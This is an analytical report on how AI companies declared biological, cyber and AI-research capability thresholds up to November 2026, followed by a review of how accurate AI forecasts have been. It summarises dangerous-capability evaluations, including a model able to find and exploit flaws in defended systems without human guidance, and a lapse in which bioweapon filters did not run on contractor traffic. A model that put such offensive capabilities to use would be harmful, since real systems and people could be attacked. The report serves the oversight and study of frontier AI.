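| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Novice uplift not ruled out | – | Not met |
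| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, as a precaution | Below High | Below High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Novice uplift treated as met, expert uplift not met | – | Not met |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Novice uplift treated as met, expert uplift not met | – | Not met |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High, as a precaution | Critical | Below High |
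| 9 November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Expert uplift not met | – | Not met |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Critical | High |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" safeguards, which combine filters against biological misuse with stronger protection against theft of the model. Two months later, OpenAI gave its first High rating in biology to ChatGPT agent. Its first High rating for cyber ability came almost seven months after that, and its first Critical rating, also for cyber ability, came another seven months later. The GPT-5.6 models came between those two cyber ratings, and OpenAI rated them High in biology and cybersecurity but not in AI self-improvement.

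In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High threshold in AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol, a smaller model released the same day, did not, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). No model had reached the Critical threshold in biology or AI self-improvement.

These are all release dates, and the companies may have had models with these abilities earlier. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it was deploying *externally* at High in AI self-improvement, so an internal model may have reached that level sooner. Anthropic also disclosed in August that it had a model it did not plan to release.

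An early declaration did not always mean that safeguards were promptly in place, either. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on contractors' traffic until April 2026. Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, according to a report on Webull.

### Assumed as a precaution or shown to be met

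Most of the biological entries in the table record capabilities that a company could not rule out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. In the summary, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but it is less certain in the detailed section. There it writes that it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model passes the threshold, that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as passing, and that this model's results mean it *may* pass.

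Anthropic's confidence hasn't risen steadily, either. In May 2025 it could not rule out novice uplift. By April 2026, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, it thought the preview of Claude Mythos had "likely crossed" the threshold. Five months later it again treated a model, this time a more capable one, as having crossed the threshold as a precaution.

Anthropic's evidence for novice uplift comes mostly from written or computer-based tests. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, and far outscored experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. On another test, on DNA order screening, it met every criterion for one of ten pathogens, but even the lower level of concern requires all ten. Anthropic plans to drop that test because a good score may not mean that a design would work.

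OpenAI based its September rating on four tests of laboratory knowledge. Because the model refused some questions, OpenAI also calculated an upper bound that counts every refusal as a success.

| Test | Threshold | Score | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
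| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

GPT-6 Astra passes three of the four tests on the upper bound but only two on its plain score. OpenAI suspects that the last two tests in the table are too easy for current models, and without them the model would have one pass and one failure. OpenAI concluded that the model should "precautionarily" count as High, and added that laboratory trials with people might change this. These results are a reasonable basis for adding safeguards, but weak evidence that novices can now do what the threshold describes.

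OpenAI at first had the same kind of doubt about cyber ability, announcing that it could not rule out Critical ability in its next model. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra, it had concluded that the model met the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, the model could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and build attacks on them without step-by-step human guidance.

Cyber ability is much easier to demonstrate than novice uplift. A tester can give a model real software on an isolated computer and see whether the exploit it writes works. Demonstrating novice uplift requires a long laboratory trial like Active Site's.

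This difference could reverse the apparent order of two abilities. Suppose AI gains a biological and a cyber ability on the same day in January 2026. The biological tests are slow and indirect, so the company can no longer rule out the ability from June 2025 but can't prove it until June 2027. The cyber tests are quick, so the corresponding dates are December 2025 and February 2026. A company that declares a threshold reached when it can't rule out the ability would declare biology six months before cyber, while a company that waits for proof would declare cyber 16 months before biology.

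The order at OpenAI depends on whether precautionary ratings are counted. If they are, the order is novice biology, cyber, then AI research. If only firm findings count, Critical cyber ability comes first, in September 2026, and High self-improvement follows in November, but it isn't clear where biology belongs. OpenAI writes in the GPT-6.2 card, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that the models "meet" the High threshold in biology. But OpenAI had also written in its overall findings on GPT-6 Astra that the model reached High, then called that rating precautionary in the biology section. Mowshowitz notes that scores on the High-level biology tests had slipped slightly since then, so new test results are unlikely to have made the rating a firm finding.

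### Why expert uplift remained undeclared

Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and to rate its help from 0 to 4. A 4 means the model offered rare insights that only a few world-leading experts could provide. The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert had yet given one of Anthropic's models a 4.

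Another exercise tested something closer to the threshold. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The two teams that included experts in plant disease scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. If AI can make a generalist's plan hard to distinguish from a specialist's, it is already replacing some expertise. However, five teams are too few to settle much, and CB-2 concerns a handful of world-leading experts rather than ordinary specialists.

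Anthropic put more weight on the model's weaknesses: poor original ideas, poor strategic judgement, overconfidence, and mistakes that only an expert would notice. The model gave optimistic plans and dismissed real obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors. The model is therefore less useful to novices than its test scores suggest, and a team still needs someone with the expertise the model is supposed to replace.

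The November results continued the trend but did not reach the threshold. Graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce what teams produced with it in 16 hours, according to passages from Anthropic's card quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 had been 8.4 days. However, no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

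Fifteen eight-hour days are 120 hours, or 7.5 times the 16 hours the teams had. If "substantial" help meant doubling an expert's speed, as Ånestrand suggested it might, Mythos 5.2 would easily meet that standard on this estimate, at least for planning. It does not reach CB-2 because that threshold requires AI to replace rare experts, not merely save them time. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short but wants to know what score would have changed the verdict.

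OpenAI reached a similar conclusion by other means. It invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would reveal dangerous ideas in response to simple, open-ended requests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that the experts found the model struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative or new.

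The tests are still changing. OpenAI used to run three tests for the Critical level in biology. In September 2026 it began to retire two of them and added three new ones, and GPT-6 Astra stayed below the threshold on all four current tests. At least one of those thresholds is preliminary. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI added a simulated laboratory in which the model had to run several weeks of harmless experiments without help. This is directly relevant to the part of the Critical definition about working without people, but OpenAI hasn't decided what result would be worrying, so no score on this test could yet lead to a declaration.

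Both companies therefore seem to declare novice uplift when they can't rule it out, but to withhold expert uplift until they have stronger evidence. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it called its verdict on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Under the standard it had applied to novice uplift a year before, that much doubt might have been enough for a declaration. gentic.news, a small AI news site, argues that gaps in measurement push such verdicts towards "not crossed", and suggests adding intermediate warning levels. Anthropic did respond to its doubt by restricting access to advanced biological research with Mythos 5 and again with Mythos 5.1, so the safeguards came before the declaration.

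### Thresholds whose wording changed

Anthropic has also changed its thresholds for AI research and novel weapons since its February report, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It revised the novel-weapons threshold on 26 May to "better track the threat model of concern". The current threshold for AI research is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was the fifth version of the policy in under five months.

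The differences are large over a longer period. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, a model reached the higher biological threshold if it could substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, for example by designing new weapons or greatly speeding up existing work. A model reached the lower threshold for AI research if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

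| | May 2025 | Since mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher biological threshold | Substantially improve a state's weapons programme | Replace scarce, world-leading experts in developing a new weapon |
| AI research | Replace an entry-level remote researcher | Double the pace of AI progress, or come close to replacing the company's researchers |

In June, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That wording is close to the 2025 description of the higher biological threshold, and the model might well have met that threshold. The comparison is loose, because neither document defines how much help is "significant" or "substantial", and a well-resourced group need not be a state. But Anthropic had revised the threshold two weeks before making the statement, and it judged that Mythos 5 did not meet the new version.

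Anthropic has a good reason for the new wording. If the main obstacle to a new weapon is that hardly anyone knows how to design one, an AI could save a weapons programme a lot of time on routine work without making the weapon any more likely. The new threshold focuses on that obstacle. But it is probably harder to reach, and it is stricter than the usual meaning of expert uplift, which is substantial help for specialists. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 comes close to an admission that AI already provides that help.

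The unbroken series of "not met" verdicts from 2025 to late 2026 therefore didn't all use the same standard. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay in declaring expert uplift is due to the models and how much to the revision. Anthropic could show the revision's effect by judging each new model against both the old and new wording for a year or so, as statistical agencies do when they change how they calculate inflation.

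### The disputed verdict on AI research

The wording of the threshold matters just as much for AI research. In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold because AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress, and because the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones.

Outsiders soon questioned such verdicts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra reports that in the same week Anthropic told prospective investors, in the filing for its share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for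 dramatic acceleration. She thought Anthropic had already met it. On 9 November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again judged that the threshold had not been met. Mowshowitz, who accepted the company's verdict on biology, rejected this one.

Part of the disagreement is about whether the doubling in progress must be attributable to AI. As Cotra summarises the policy, an actual or expected doubling of overall progress is enough if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic's September explanation instead refers to a doubling *attributable* to AI. METR's estimates imply an overall speed-up of about 1.9 times and an AI-driven one of about 1.7. On Cotra's reading, 1.9 is almost at the threshold, and a company that expected any further acceleration would have reached it. On the stricter reading, 1.7 is still too low. Both readings are defensible, but the threshold is a poor warning if reaching it depends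 on which reading the company prefers.

Eight days after Anthropic's verdict, OpenAI declared that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its High level in AI self-improvement. The two decisions are compatible because OpenAI's level depends on how much the model helps each researcher, while Anthropic's threshold depends on how fast the whole company's models improve. Faster researchers still have to wait for computing power and experiments, so OpenAI's level should be reached first even if the two companies' models are equally good.

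### Unequal levels and companies that grade themselves

The same problem affects any comparison between domains. "High" in biology describes what a novice could achieve, so it depends on human skill as well as on the model. Critical cyber ability is entirely digital, while Critical biological ability requires either a dangerous new idea or a laboratory that runs without people. OpenAI's framework doesn't make these thresholds equally difficult and was never meant to. The company uses the labels to decide which precautions to take, so a model that is Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology isn't necessarily better overall at hacking than at biology.

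Some comparisons are still valid despite this objection. Within biology, the expert threshold is harder than the novice one by design, and both companies have declared only the novice threshold reached. Comparisons of one threshold over time are also valid if its wording stays the same. OpenAI rated the GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity and GPT-6 Astra Critical, which is good evidence of a real increase in ability. The claim that biology came before cyber is much weaker, since it compares different thresholds and no longer holds if one counts only firm findings.

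Companies also choose the tests, set the thresholds and announce the results. Declaring a threshold met can force a company to delay a release, restrict its customers or spend more on security, so companies have a motive to find that a model falls just short. They also have some incentive to declare a threshold met, because a dramatic rating advertises a powerful model and a company that misses a real danger may be blamed for it later. Companies sometimes make such declarations despite these burdens. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, which required the company to encrypt copies of the model, monitor its internal use and pause work that did not comply with the new rules.

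Outside review helps, though so far it has been strongest for AI research. METR did not think Anthropic's February risk report adequately supported its conclusion in that area. METR had access to much more private information for its November review, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing most of its best evidence. Judgments about expert uplift rely on small panels. Only three chemists rated Mythos 5.1, for example, and they disagreed about whether it was as good as a specialist or useless. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", though he considers its decisions mostly good.

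The record gives little reason to hope that biological thresholds will provide advance notice of AGI. The novice declaration came early and meant only that a company could no longer be sure its model was below the threshold. No company had yet made the expert declaration, which should be the more serious warning, when OpenAI announced that its model was substantially speeding up AI research. A government that waited for the expert declaration before preparing for rapid progress in AI would have started too late to have plans ready by November 2026.

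## How accurate recent AI forecasts have been

OpenAI raised its biological and chemical risk rating to High in July 2025, sooner than many forecasters expected. Around the start of that year, 421 people took a survey about the coming year in AI, and the median respondent saw a 30% chance that OpenAI would do this.

Events with a 30% chance happen often, so this alone proves little, but a wider comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, checked forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what a leader expected within six months took six to 18 months.

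### Todd's questions and results

Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so he could compare his own forecasts, as well as other people's, with what happened.

| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
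| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On both benchmarks Todd had expected more than most of the panel, and AI still passed his figure a year early.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that low scores tend to grow exponentially. If a score rises from 5% to 10% in six months, a linear trend would bring it to 20% a year later, but continued doubling would bring it to 40%.

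Todd counts three of his five formal forecasts as within the range he gave and two, on mathematics and programming, as misses that predicted much slower progress than occurred. The tally is provisional because two of the three successes, on revenue and METR's time horizon, were forecasts for the end of 2026, and his median revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high. The two misses probably share a cause, since better reasoning models would raise scores in both subjects. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

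The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights.

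The forecast was wrong about order as well as timing. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, the median date for solving such a problem was 2050, three years after the median for HLMI. If the only error had been that everything happened faster than expected, machines would have outperformed people at every task before solving such a problem.

### Other questions give other verdicts

Todd wrote after the results were known and could choose which ones to discuss. The organisers of the 2025 survey fixed their questions beforehand, and Epoch AI reports a more mixed record.

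| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
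| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents' FrontierMath forecast was almost exact. They predicted 40% for the end of 2025. Months later, Todd predicted 32% for a date a year further off. The respondents were mostly junior people in AI who followed the subject closely and expected fast progress, so they were not typical forecasters.

Even these respondents underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey had given them a slightly outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. If they had started from the correct $6.4 billion and assumed it would triple, which was the top of the range many had in mind, they would still have forecast only $19.2 billion.

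Lists of famous predictions suggest the opposite bias. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions. Of the five it had settled by August 2026, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Another was the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would soon write 90% of code, which jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* also lists as premature.

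Predictions that get attention tend to be bold, so a list of them will include many that were too early. The Ledger also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true. Todd's "slightly too fast" and the Ledger's one success in five can therefore describe much the same record.

Todd's ranking of the groups may not last either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 resolved questions about AI and other risks from a 2022 tournament. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The questions favored these rules because many concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Still, extending the recent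 trend would also have been more accurate than most of LEAP's forecasts for AI.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contains dozens of specific predictions, so it is unusually easy to check. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 by pace. A score of 100% means that events kept up with the scenario, and 50% means that they moved half as fast. The scenario forecast that a leading AI company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, between two and three months after publication. OpenAI reached that value six months after publication, so the valuation forecast scored 44%.

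| | Measure | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Capability | 80% time horizon for coding | 100% pace | 104% or 66% |
| Capability | AI's speed-up of AI software research | 100% pace | 17% |
| Money | Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Money | A company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
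| Money | Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

In 2025, AI capabilities were mostly behind the scenario, while revenue was slightly ahead and has since moved well ahead. Computing power mostly grew as forecast, except perhaps for the largest single training run. Progress on the time horizon matched a typical run of the scenario's underlying model but fell well short of the graph published with the scenario, which contained an error.

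The 17% needs careful interpretation because Lifland and Kokotajlo later lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in April 2025, as they explained in comments on the newsletter Second Thoughts. If the scenario had the speed-up rising from 1.3 to 1.5 and the true figure rose from 1.1 to 1.3, the increase would be the same, but the measured pace would be close to zero because the true figure would only have reached the scenario's starting point. By November, after METR's study of Anthropic, the group's estimate of AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Nobody can observe this speed-up directly, and its assessment changed more than that of any other measure.

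The overall figure of 65% also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first. A plain average of the predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70 to 90%, after dropping some old predictions and adding newer data. Their biggest error was expecting public concern about AI to rise, which it hadn't in the poll they had chosen. The Chinese government also hadn't merged the country's AI projects, which the scenario has it doing in mid-2026.

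Kokotajlo and the newsletter's author disagree about how much the revenue figures reveal about AI's abilities. Kokotajlo regards revenue as fairly direct evidence of what AI can do in the real world. The newsletter's author replied that revenue was extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but low for AI as capable as its benchmark scores imply.

### Why the biological anchors estimate came out late

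The median of Cotra's 2020 forecast, 2052, was too late mainly because she put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year instead of about 200%. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, which found that by 2019 programs needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, a leading program from 2012. That is an improvement of about 70% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because she reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a narrow, well-defined test, but nobody could yet aim directly at transformative AI.

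*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that later research found measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Progress is slow on easy tasks, such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and fast at the frontier. A rough calculation shows the effect of each assumption. It assumes that AGI requires twelve orders of magnitude more effective computing power than was available in 2020 and that growth is constant.

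| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective computing power | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 30% algorithmic progress | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| The image study's 70%, unadjusted | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| The later estimate of 200% | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| 200%, with the other growth inputs corrected too | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Cotra's downward adjustment accounts for about four of the ten years, and the choice of study accounts for most of the rest. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, had criticised the model for using single values instead of ranges for such inputs. Ranges would have given more probability to early dates.

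*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that this is too lenient on Cotra, because the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI requires, and she got that seriously wrong. Researchers have now measured the growth rates, but they can't measure the requirement until AGI exists, so the corrected calculation is still a forecast. If AGI needed fifteen orders of magnitude instead of twelve, the last row would be almost 15 years.

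### The dates company leaders now give

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. DeepMind's more recent statements give earlier or more precise dates, and the date Anthropic predicted is almost here.

| Forecaster | Stated in | Forecast | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Two to three years | A system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind |
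| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | November 2026 | 65% before 2028 | "Minimal AGI", an AI that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can |
| Anthropic | 2025 | By early 2027 | "Powerful AI", which matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields |

In June, Hassabis forecast that AGI would arrive in three to five years, but by October he had shortened that to two to three years, according to the Chinese news report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026). The June range ran from mid-2029 to mid-2031, and the new one runs from October 2028 to October 2029, so its late end is more than a year and a half earlier.

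*'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes Hassabis's proposed "Einstein Test" for AGI, in which an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity. Hardly any human could pass it. Legg's standard for "minimal AGI" is much lower, which may be why his date is earlier. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, 2026) calls his 65% estimate provisional, but it can be scored because it is a probability rather than a range of years.

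Of these predictions, Anthropic's has the earliest deadline. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but criticizes it for being imprecise and lacking earlier milestones to check. Greenblatt proposes a more precise definition and estimates the chance that the prediction comes true under it at around 6%.

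### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

No forecast of AGI has yet resolved under an agreed definition, so it is unclear whether AGI will also come sooner than most forecasters say. Until AGI arrives, a deadline such as Musk's can pass and show that a forecast was too early, but nothing can show that a median of 2050 was too late.

Whether an error carries over also depends on its cause. The experts misjudged the virology test partly because they did not know how well human teams did, which has no bearing on the pace of progress. In the laboratory trial, forecasters expected too much. An older Open Philanthropy analysis found a similar split in a Metaculus tournament, where forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

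Two people could both expect AGI in 24 years for different reasons. One thinks that benchmarks capture everything that matters. The other expects AI to master the benchmarks in five years and then take another 19 to master work they don't capture, such as managing people or running long projects. If benchmark progress turns out to be twice as fast as they expected, the first person should shorten their forecast to 12 years, but the second need only shorten theirs to 21.5.

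The groups' records don't correspond closely to their AGI dates either. Superforecasters were slower than experts in Todd's comparison, yet their conditional median for AGI on LEAP was three years earlier. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that forecasts for the 32 narrower milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers had been about right overall, but researchers still moved their median for HLMI thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

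The inference is strongest for abilities close to what the benchmarks measure. Anyone who expected coding automation in the 2030s because they thought coding scores would rise slowly has good reason to choose an earlier date. The inference is weaker for AI that beats top experts in every field, because that also depends on work with no clear score.

Forecasters may read too much into a few months of results. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how forecast dates for AGI moved earlier after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, then moved later in the second half of 2025, although AI improved steadily throughout.
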